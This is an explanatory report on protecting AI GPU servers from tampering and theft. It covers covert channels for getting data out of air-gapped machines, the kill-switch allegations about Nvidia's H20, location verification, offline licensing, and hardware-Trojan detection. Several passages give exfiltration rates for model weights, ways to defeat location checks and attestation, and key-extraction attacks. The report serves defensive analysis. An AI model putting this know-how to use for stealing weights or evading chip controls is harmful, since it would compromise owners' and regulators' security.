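The next table gives ranges and rates from Guri and from Park and colleagues. The last two columns show how long a 256-bit encryption key and a one-terabyte model would each take to transmit at those rates, without allowing for errors.

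| Source of the signal | Range | Bits per second | Time for a key | Time for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk activity light | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| Radio from memory | 3 m | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Radio from a graphics card | 1–7 m | 100–400 | 0.6–2.6 seconds | 630–2,500 years |
| Noise from a power supply | Up to 5 m | Up to 50 | 5 seconds | 5,100 years |
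| Infrared light from a security camera | Tens of metres | 20 | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| Current in the power line | Depends on the wiring | 10 | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Fan noise | Up to 8 m | 0.25 | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Heat | 40 cm | 0.002 | 32 hours | 110 million years |

The fastest result comes from *LED-it-GO* (2017), which used a hard drive's activity light. The method needs a light sensor with a clear view of the computer. According to Park and colleagues, a smartphone camera could read only about 120 bits a second from the same light.

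All these methods need malware already inside the air gap and a receiver within range. Park and colleagues also assume that nothing interferes with the signal, which is unlikely in a room full of servers. Even in Guri's tests, a key sent at full speed over 3 metres would arrive with roughly five to ten wrong bits, so the malware would have to send it more than once or add error correction.

An employee might unknowingly bring in the receiver. Park and colleagues point out that secure sites often allow phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) tested smartwatches, whose microphones can pick up sound between 18 and 22 kilohertz, too high for most people to hear. The watch or phone would need malware as well.

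Owners can block many of these signals, for example by banning phones, removing speakers and covering lights. A Faraday cage (a metal enclosure) blocks radio, but *ODINI* (2018) used low-frequency magnetic fields, which pass through such cages.

A few channels can also carry data into an isolated system. *aIR-Jumper* (2017) used infrared light and security cameras to send data in both directions, so an attacker outside a building could in principle signal to malware that controlled the cameras. Two computers within 40 centimetres of each other can also exchange messages by heating up and measuring the temperature. This method carries eight bits an hour, which could be enough for a command that sets off a payload. Putting an isolated server in the same rack as a connected one might make this possible, although nobody appears to have tried it with GPU servers.

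The experiments in the table used ordinary PCs, and some would not transfer easily to data-centre GPUs. The graphics-card method works by displaying special images on a monitor, which data-centre GPUs don't normally have. A single data-centre GPU can draw hundreds of watts, so varying its workload might produce a stronger power-line signal than a PC can, but the other GPUs on the same supply could easily mask it.

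### Has anyone used a covert channel in a real attack?

ESET found no confirmed or suspected use of such a channel in the 17 sets of malware it reviewed. It noted that people had claimed to see such attacks, but nobody had published a case other experts could verify. GoldenJackal and APT31 also used USB drives.

These findings are better evidence of what attackers prefer than of what they can do. A USB drive is faster and more reliable than any channel in the table, so attackers have little reason to use radio noise while drives still work. ESET also learns about attacks mainly from its software on customers' computers, and that software would probably miss a signal from a malicious circuit.

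The bugged typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow leaked secrets by radio through parts added for that purpose, not through accidental noise from ordinary components. Someone who tampered with a GPU server during shipping could also add a small transmitter, which might send data farther than malware alone could.

### Why an air gap protects against theft better than sabotage

Sabotage can succeed without any data leaving the facility. For example, a modified GPU could start producing wrong results when a timer runs out, and an air gap would not prevent this. Data theft requires getting the data to the attacker, so its difficulty depends on how much data there is.

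At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a second to send. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits and takes 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. If the attacker compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the transfer would still take more than 60 years. A thousand servers sending different parts at the same time could send the uncompressed model in about three months, but they would have to avoid interfering with each other, and each would need a receiver within a few metres.

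A slow channel can still leak a lot of text. At 1,000 bits a second, malware could send about 11 megabytes in a day, or several thousand pages. That could include passwords, users' questions or a description of how the owner trained the model. An air gap therefore protects a large model much better than it protects smaller secrets like these.

These calculations don't apply to an insider who carries data out on a storage device. A one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about half an hour to copy at 500 megabytes a second. An owner who is mainly worried about having a model stolen would probably benefit more from checking what people carry out than from shielding the room against radio.

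Nearly all the known malware was for espionage, which seems to contradict all this. One reason is that spies usually want documents, which are small and fit easily on a USB drive. Another is that ESET's review covered only malware that can send data back across the gap. Malware built only for sabotage would not need to do that, so the review would have left it out. The simulation malware fast16, for example, might not have qualified. We therefore can't infer much from the review about how common sabotage is.

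### What isolation costs the owner

Staff have to carry every update into an air-gapped network by hand, so known flaws often stay unpatched longer. These flaws matter less while attackers can't reach the network, but malware that gets in may be able to exploit them on many machines and spread quickly. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, warned that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

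If an isolated site waits before installing an update, other customers may find out first that the update is malicious. But the delay would have to be very long to be reliable. Some of Juniper's unauthorised code went unnoticed for about three years, so a customer who waited three months before each update would still have installed it.

Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to notice an attack. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send back automatically, and products on an isolated network can't send them. ESET thinks this is partly why some of the malware it reviewed was active for years before anyone found it. ProjectSauron, which hid stolen files in a concealed part of a USB drive, went undetected for about five years. An owner can monitor the network from inside, but has to recognise an unfamiliar attack without learning from other victims.

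Manual transfers also take a lot of work. On the most sensitive networks, staff may inspect every incoming file and sometimes retype the data instead of copying it. Nobody could do that with a modern training set or a model containing billions of numbers.

### How the degrees of isolation compare

Every row of the table except the first describes a GPU server that already contains a hidden modification. The one-way column covers only transfers into the network. Most entries follow from how each arrangement works rather than from tests on GPU servers.

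| What the attacker wants to do | Ordinary internet connection | Private cluster behind a firewall | One-way transfer inwards | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in from outside | Possible | Possible through a mistake or an allowed path | Only with a malicious file, and without seeing the result | Only if someone carries something in |
| Send live commands | Yes | Sometimes, through allowed traffic | Possibly, hidden in incoming data | Only with a radio implant or a covert channel |
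| Supply new instructions later | Yes | Yes, for example in an update | Yes, in an incoming file | Yes, but only as often as people bring in files |
| Receive reports | Yes | Sometimes, through allowed traffic | Only on a drive, by radio implant or through a covert channel | Only on a drive, by radio implant or through a covert channel |
| Steal a one-terabyte model | Yes | Possibly, but the transfer is easy to notice | Only if someone carries it out | Only if someone carries it out |
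| Steal a short key | Yes | Yes, if any traffic can leave | Possibly, through a covert channel or in a returned part | Possibly, through a covert channel or in a returned part |
| Set off a payload with a pattern in data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone brings in the data |
| Set off a payload with a timer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow the GPU, stop it or corrupt its results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

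## Do Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch?

No public evidence shows that Nvidia's chips contain a kill switch. China's internet regulator raised the suspicion in July 2025 without publishing technical evidence, and Nvidia denies it. Nvidia offers software that can estimate a GPU's location, but it can't switch a GPU off or locate one that has no connection. Researchers have proposed a design called offline licensing that could stop an isolated GPU, but no GPU sold so far is publicly known to use it.

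### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a slimmed-down H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to allow it again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and to submit documents about them.

The regulator's statement, which TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes at length, gave two reasons. US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Neither reason is evidence about the H20 itself, because the lawmakers were asking for functions to be added and the experts' claim concerns what Nvidia could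 build. The statement did not include a test result or describe any suspicious circuit or firmware.

It may have been referring to Bill Foster, a US congressman and trained physicist who co-sponsored a bill on chip tracking. According to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a Vietnamese news report from dientuungdung.vn, Foster thought that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained location technology. Another possible source is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper argued that leading AI chips already had many of the features that built-in controls would need, which is not the same as having the controls.

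Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A few days later, its security chief, David Reber, published a longer denial on the company's blog, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, then made a more specific claim than the regulator had, alleging that a hardware backdoor could let someone shut down the H20 remotely. The dientuungdung.vn article *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports the claim but describes no test of a chip.

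Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Its *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials who feared backdoors might well have taken both steps, but the steps would also have helped Chinese chipmakers, so they are weak evidence of what the officials knew.

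More than a year after the summons, Sharma (2026) warned about such functions in the opinion column *'Kill switch'* but gave no example of one in an Nvidia chip. Sharma wrote that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

### What Nvidia's denial can and can't establish

Heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* points out that the regulator's demand left Nvidia to prove that it does not use backdoors. No company can fully prove that. Nvidia could show its design files to a reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to confirm that the chips on sale matched them.

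Nvidia's denial is still some evidence, because the company knows its own designs better than anyone else and could lose customers around the world if somebody later found a kill switch. However, a company that had added one under a secret government order would probably issue the same denial. Nvidia's managers also can't rule out a change that an employee, a supplier or the foundry made without telling them.

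Nvidia's first statement ruled out only backdoors that give someone remote access or control, so it would not cover a timer that stopped the chip by itself. Reber's post also rules out kill switches, but it describes them as controls that disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent", so his denial may not cover a function that Nvidia had announced to buyers. He recommends independent validation of products but doesn't cite any for the H20.

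Neither statement covers what Nvidia might add later, such as a shutdown function in a signed firmware update.

### The US bills on chip location

American lawmakers want to track chips because smugglers have moved so many of them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that valued the Nvidia chips smuggled there in three months at $1 billion. Inspectors can't easily stop the smuggling by visiting buyers. US prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case set up replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

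The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. Reuters reported that May that Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they had a valid export licence. That would have been a kill switch, and it may explain why the Chinese regulator mentioned remote shutdown as well as tracking.

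The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what it would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from the bill's supporters, describes mandatory location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling, and that some of their existing business practices could count as security measures.

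The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said congressional leaders then agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but she does not mention any requirement to disable them.

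### How a location check works

The best-known method estimates a chip's distance from the time it takes to reply to a message. Transformer describes the idea, which researchers have already demonstrated with H100s:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key of its own, which proves which chip is answering.
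3. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates how far away the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer has promised to keep a GPU in Malaysia. If the GPU replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds.

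A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, since a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause a delay. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could install it in another device near the landmark server while the real chip ran in Shanghai.

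The check can't work on an air-gapped machine. The server has to receive the reply within milliseconds, so nobody could carry the messages on a USB stick. The check would also fail on a network that only lets data in, because the chip couldn't reply. An inspector could bring a landmark server into the building, but would then already know where the GPU was.

A GPU that can't respond to the check would keep working, because the check only measures distance. The maker would have to add a kill switch to stop chips that missed their checks, and it would disable every air-gapped GPU whose owner didn't have an exemption.

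### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced its own monitoring service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on each GPU server's host system, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to an online dashboard. Exame, citing Reuters, reports that the time a GPU takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can indicate which country the GPU is in.

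Nvidia says the program can't change a GPU's settings or operation. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. People often confuse this kind of reporting with control. Sharma, for example, writes that chipmakers can shut chips down through tracking systems, but then explains that these systems' readings only supply information and that a separate function would have to shut the chips down.

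Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but Nvidia now requires some customers to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it did not disclose any penalties for refusing.

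It isn't clear how much Nvidia can learn from the tool. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* says the company could see if its chips appeared in forbidden regions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. Nvidia hosts the dashboard, so the disagreement may be about who has permission to look at the data. Either way, smugglers can avoid being tracked by the tool by not installing it.

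On an isolated network, the program can run in an offline mode that saves its readings to local files. The owner can still use these to spot a failing GPU, but without a connection the program can't estimate the GPU's location from communication delays. It can collect signed evidence of which firmware a GPU is running, but only from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which came after the H100 and H20.

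### Offline licensing

Offline licensing could stop a GPU that never connects to anything. The chip would run only while it had a valid licence and would need a new one from time to time. James Petrie set out a version that could work through firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). In outline, such a scheme would work like this:

1. The maker signs and installs firmware that runs the chip at full speed only if it has a valid licence.
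2. The owner asks a licensing authority, such as a government office, for a licence for one particular chip.
3. The authority decides whether that owner may still use the chip. If so, it issues a licence for a limited amount of use and signs it with its private key.
4. The owner carries the licence to the machine, on a USB stick if necessary.
5. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for it and makes sure that nobody has used the licence before.
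6. The chip counts down the permitted use. When nothing is left, it stops or slows down until the owner supplies another licence.

Only the fourth step brings anything across the air gap, and the files would be tiny. If each licence took up 500 bytes and lasted 90 days, the owner of 1,000 GPUs would have to bring in about half a megabyte four times a year. The authority would never need to contact the chips. To disable them, it would stop issuing licences, and every GPU's licence would expire within 90 days.

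Petrie's design depends on three security features. The chip has to check signatures on its firmware, or the owner could install a version that doesn't require a licence. It has to reject older firmware, or the owner could reinstall a signed version from before the scheme began. And it needs protected memory that keeps its contents without power, or a restart might reset the count or let the owner reuse an old licence. Based on public documents, Petrie thought that the H100 already had all three, and that makers could add offline licensing to existing chips within about a year.

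He acknowledged that someone with physical access might defeat the scheme, but expected this to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The voltage attack on Nvidia's GA100 die, which was slow and needed tuning for each card, fits that expectation. The flaw in Nvidia's Booter program is a bigger problem for a firmware-based scheme, because attackers could exploit it without opening the machine. Neither attack is known to work on an H100.

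Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several virtual computers share one GPU, resembles a kill switch in that it slows down if it can't get a licence. A site without internet access can run its own licence server. This is an ordinary software licence rather than a lock on the chip. Software on the virtual computers does the checking, customers know about it when they buy, and they can still use the GPU without vGPU.

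Offline licensing would be a backdoor if it were hidden from the chip's owner, and it would trigger when a license renewal didn't arrive. An owner who had been told about the licensing would at least know that the chip could stop and roughly when.

The table compares these functions. The entries for an isolated machine follow from how each one works, not from tests.

| Function | Do Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have it? | Would it work on an isolated machine? | Could it stop the GPU? |
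|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by delay | Yes, through software that the customer installs | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence readings | Yes, through the same software | Partly, by saving them to local files | No |
| Remote shutdown command | Alleged for the H20 without public technical evidence | No, unless the command crossed the gap some other way | Yes |
| Offline licence | Not publicly known in any GPU | Yes, with an occasional delivery | Yes |
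| Shutdown function in a later signed update | Not publicly known, but Nvidia could sign one | Yes, if the owner installed it and it had its own trigger | Yes |

### The argument over built-in controls

Supporters of on-chip controls argue that a control doesn't have to be a backdoor. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed operating licences and signed reports from chips, and argued that neither would require secret monitoring or insecure hardware. If the maker tells buyers about the control, limits what it can do and lets outsiders test it, buyers can decide whether to accept it. Petrie added that offline licensing might let companies sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

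Nvidia argues that any built-in kill switch would weaken security for everyone. In his post, Reber calls such controls a "permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He points out that GPUs run in hospital scanners and air traffic systems, so an attacker who took over a kill switch could do serious harm. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign customers might buy from other suppliers.

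Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It was supposed to protect people's conversations while letting the authorities decrypt them with stored keys. The example counts against the supporters, because the government had announced the access and the design still had serious flaws. But the best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access and did not let strangers listen in. It is therefore better evidence that owners can get around a built-in control than that criminals can take it over.

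The damage an attacker could do would depend on the design. A remote shutdown command would be the most dangerous, because someone who stole its key could disable every connected GPU of that type at once. Someone who stole the key for signing offline licences could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't use it to switch off anyone else's. To switch off other people's chips, they would have to stop the authority from issuing new licences until the existing ones expired. An attacker who broke a location check could fake a GPU's position or learn its real one, but the GPU would keep working. These are inferences from the designs, and an actual product might have other weaknesses.

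Nvidia's position has changed since 2025. Reber contrasted hardware controls with optional software that the customer controls, and Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had warned that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is unworkable. Its objection to kill switches is unaffected, because Fleet Intelligence can't disable anything.

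A foreign government may worry less about hackers than about the US government using a control as intended, and better security would not address that worry. An air gap would not protect chips that need an offline licence, since the licensing authority could disable them by not renewing it. A licence that lasted for the life of the machine would remove that risk, but also the authority's control over the chip.

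## How can an owner check for tampering or limit its effect?

Checking which firmware a GPU is running is much easier than checking whether its circuits match the original design. Researchers have found altered circuits by imaging chips, but imaging destroys the chip and usually requires design files that GPU buyers don't have. Checking a GPU's results on other hardware is often more practical, because it can expose sabotage without anyone finding the altered part. None of these checks can prove that a GPU hasn't been tampered with, so an owner also has to limit what a compromised one could do.

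| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Faults that appear during the test | A payload whose trigger the test doesn't contain | Only the GPU |
| Power and timing measurements | Unexpected activity, or extra circuits in a small chip | Probably a small circuit in a chip as large as a GPU | Usually a trusted chip to compare with |
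| Imaging of opened chips | Added or swapped circuits | Swaps that look identical, and every chip left unopened | A laboratory and usually the design files |
| Firmware comparison | Altered files in flash memory | Malicious firmware from the maker, and code the owner can't read | A trustworthy copy of the firmware |
| Attestation | Unapproved or outdated firmware | Altered circuits, and malicious firmware from the maker | The maker's certificates and reference values |
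| Checks on results | Wrong answers | Stolen data, and errors too small to distinguish from rounding | A processor the owner trusts |

### Functional tests

A functional test gives the chip an input and compares its output with the correct answer. Factories do this to find manufacturing defects. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that engineers generate these tests from the original design, usually to catch particular kinds of defect, such as a wire stuck at one value. A Trojan is not in that design, so no test targets it.

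Tests on a finished chip run at full speed, but Islam and colleagues note that testers can observe little of what happens inside. Companies also hire experts to attack their own chips, but the results depend heavily on the experts' skill. There is no standard platform for assessing the security of AI accelerators, so a buyer can't ask for a certificate from a recognised test. Most existing tools check performance and general correctness instead. GPU buyers also can't run source-code checks like the one Hasan and colleagues ran on NVDLA.

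Functional tests are still worth running because they take few resources and would catch a careless saboteur. Islam and colleagues describe NVBitFI, a tool that deliberately introduces errors into programs on Nvidia GPUs. An owner could use it with these tests beforehand to find out which errors visibly damage a model and which would go unnoticed.

### Power and timing measurements

A chip's power use changes with the work it does, so a sensitive meter can sometimes detect activity that doesn't affect the output. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on a microcontroller, a simple chip of the kind that manages sensors and motors in drones. The researchers trained an AI model on 1,600 recordings of the chip's normal power use while it encrypted data. They then installed firmware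 with four malicious changes and made 2,000 more recordings. The model flagged 93.2% of these, at a threshold that also flagged 1% of normal recordings.

Separate tests of each change gave very different results.

| Malicious change | Recordings flagged, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| An extra calculation when the input starts with a particular value | 100% |
| A delay after each encryption | 99.8% |
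| One wrong bit in each encrypted message | 52.6% |
| A hidden command that returns a secret | 0% |

The model did not detect the hidden command because nobody used it during the recordings. Thummala and colleagues expected this and included the command to show that power measurements cover only code that runs during the test. The single wrong bit may be the more worrying result for a GPU owner, since a saboteur would probably want subtle corruption.

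The paper describes the 93.2% as a detection rate for tampered devices, but all the recordings came from one chip in one session. All four changes were in firmware, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect an altered circuit. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would also flag about 100 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 clean ones, and the owner would have to investigate or discard them.

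*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) tested a way to detect actual Trojan circuits, including dormant ones, using public recordings of eight Trojans on an FPGA, all designed to leak an encryption key. The method separates each recording into its frequencies, because a Trojan's counter may switch at a regular rate even while the Trojan is dormant. It correctly classified 89.6% of recordings when the Trojan was dormant, with results ranging from 77.3% to 100%, and 92.3% when it was active. Guessing would score about 50%.

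Those figures also come from a single FPGA, at 25 °C. More importantly, Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each Trojan, using recordings with and without it, but a GPU owner would not know which Trojan to train for. When the researchers added simulated differences between chips, accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to between 88.7% and 80.4%, depending on the size of the differences.

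A Trojan can also slightly slow the signals on the wires it connects to. Measuring these delays takes special equipment and detailed knowledge of how normal chips behave. An owner can easily time whole programs, which would reveal a GPU that runs 10% slow but not a circuit that delays one signal by a fraction of a nanosecond.

Most power and timing methods need a reference chip known to be clean. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls this impractical in global supply chains, where a buyer may have no trusted chip. If every GPU of a type contains the same Trojan, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* adds that power and timing measurements rarely show where in the chip a suspicious signal originates, so even a correct alarm might be hard to confirm.

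A power meter outside the server is probably more useful for simpler checks, such as whether a GPU is working when its firmware reports that it is idle.

### Opening chips and imaging their circuits

The most direct way to find an altered circuit is to open the chip and compare it with its design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best-known test of this, which Endres Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. They had four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre technology, and the design files for each. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the design files. The others then tried to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

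The team exposed the lowest layers of each chip, took several thousand images with an electron microscope and used software to compare them with the altered files. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of circuits. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells.

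Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reused the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They compared the positions of vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers, which appear as bright dots. They tested this method on the 24 changes that had replaced one standard cell with another.

| Chip generation | Cells replaced | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
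|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method found everything, but bright spots in the 65-nanometre images caused many false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms in three of the four chip generations, though their figures show a reduction in only two.

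They also found that some standard cells do different jobs but have identical patterns of vias, so sharper images of the same kind would not tell them apart. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, most of them pairing a cell that passes a signal on unchanged with one that inverts it. An attacker could swap one for the other without moving any wires. To show what this could do, the team altered the layout of a small open-source processor so that every program had full privileges. This took two swaps with the 28-nanometre cells and three with the 65-nanometre ones.

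They never manufactured that processor, and its Trojan had no trigger, so anyone who tested the privilege rules would have noticed it. A chip's designer can also avoid the problem by leaving out the nine types of cell in those five pairs, which made the 28-nanometre design only 0.013% larger. But the designer has to do this before manufacture, and a GPU buyer can't make that choice.

Imaging an H100 would be much harder. It is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as they shrink, though this is based on only one 28-nanometre chip. A larger chip would also produce more false alarms. At the 2023 rate of roughly one per 3,000 cells, a GPU with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000.

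The bigger obstacle is that both studies relied on trusted design files. A buyer without them could still open several chips and compare them, which would reveal a Trojan in some of them but not one they all shared. A neutral inspector could also get access to the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors might review chip designs and then check a few randomly chosen chips against them. That would require the maker's cooperation, and probably pressure from governments.

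Some imaging methods leave the chip intact, but they aren't yet a practical alternative. Dorschel and colleagues explain that detailed X-ray scans have so far needed a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator) and that infrared images aren't detailed enough.

### How many chips would an owner have to open?

An owner who can open only some chips has to hope that the sample includes an altered one. If a fraction p of a large batch is altered, and the owner opens n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

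1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an owner inspects 300 randomly chosen chips from a batch, and the inspection recognises every altered chip. If 1% of the batch is altered, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the owner has about a 95% chance of finding the tampering. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, that chance falls to about 3%.

| Share of chips altered | 30 opened | 300 opened | 3,000 opened |
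|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Real inspections would do worse. If the laboratory recognised only half of the altered chips it examined, opening 300 chips from a batch with 1% altered would detect the tampering 78% of the time. At $30,000 per GPU, this would destroy $9 million worth of hardware, in addition to the laboratory's fee.

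Sampling works best when a change to the foundry's masks affects every chip, because opening one could be enough to find it. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), a foundry could use a separate mask to alter only part of a batch, so a few clean samples don't show that the rest are clean. A second set of masks for an advanced GPU would be expensive and involve more people who might reveal the tampering. Someone who intercepts a shipment can alter a handful of servers much more cheaply, and sampling is very unlikely to find those. Inspecting every circuit board for added parts makes more sense in that case, since it doesn't destroy anything.

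### Comparing firmware

An owner can copy a board's flash memory and compare it with a file from the maker or with copies from other boards of the same model. Reading the memory chip directly with separate equipment is safer than requesting a copy through the device, because malicious firmware could return a clean copy. Stuxnet returned clean code when engineers inspected an infected controller.

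Some differences don't indicate tampering, since each board may store its own serial number and settings. The comparison also can't cover the boot ROM inside the GPU if the maker provides no way to read it. A match shows only that the owner has the same firmware as everyone else. Juniper's official releases contained unauthorised code for years, so its customers would have found matches throughout that time.

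Even so, comparing files with other customers would make it harder for a maker to send signed malicious firmware to a single customer undetected. If customers published the hashes of the files they received, they could easily see that one hash differed from the rest.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a device report on its own firmware in a way that is hard to fake. On a GPU it works roughly like this:

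1. As the GPU starts, its root of trust calculates a hash of each piece of firmware.
2. The owner's computer sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The GPU signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that only it holds.
4. The owner's computer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the maker's list of approved versions.

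An air-gapped site can do this if someone carries in the certificates and the list, though its staff may learn late that the maker has withdrawn a key. The report can show that an administrator forgot an update or that someone installed an old version with a known flaw.

The H100's attestation report identifies the signed firmware that is running but doesn't cover the circuits, so a GPU with a Trojan in its arithmetic units could still produce a perfect report. Attestation also doesn't protect against a malicious maker, because the maker builds the root of trust, signs the firmware and writes the list of approved versions. Islam and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as proof that work is running in an uncompromised state.

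Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, but someone with physical access to a server can extract some of them. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's main processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. From this data they worked out secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to protect data and sign attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that some of the keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

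The team took the keys from the host's processor, not from a GPU. But Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the host being genuine, so an attacker with those keys could run AI work without the promised protection while the customer received reports that nothing was wrong. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

*TEE.fail* (2025) notes that two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked on an older generation of Intel's server processors. Intel still considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protection, and AMD also planned no fix. These attacks matter most to customers who rent GPUs in someone else's building. The owner of an air-gapped cluster controls the building, but a technician or someone who intercepted the server could still attach a device to carry out such an attack.

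### Checking the results

An owner who can't inspect a GPU's circuits can still check its results. The simplest way is to repeat a calculation on a second GPU, but this fails if both GPUs have the same modification, just as comparing two computers would have failed at a site where fast16 had infected both.

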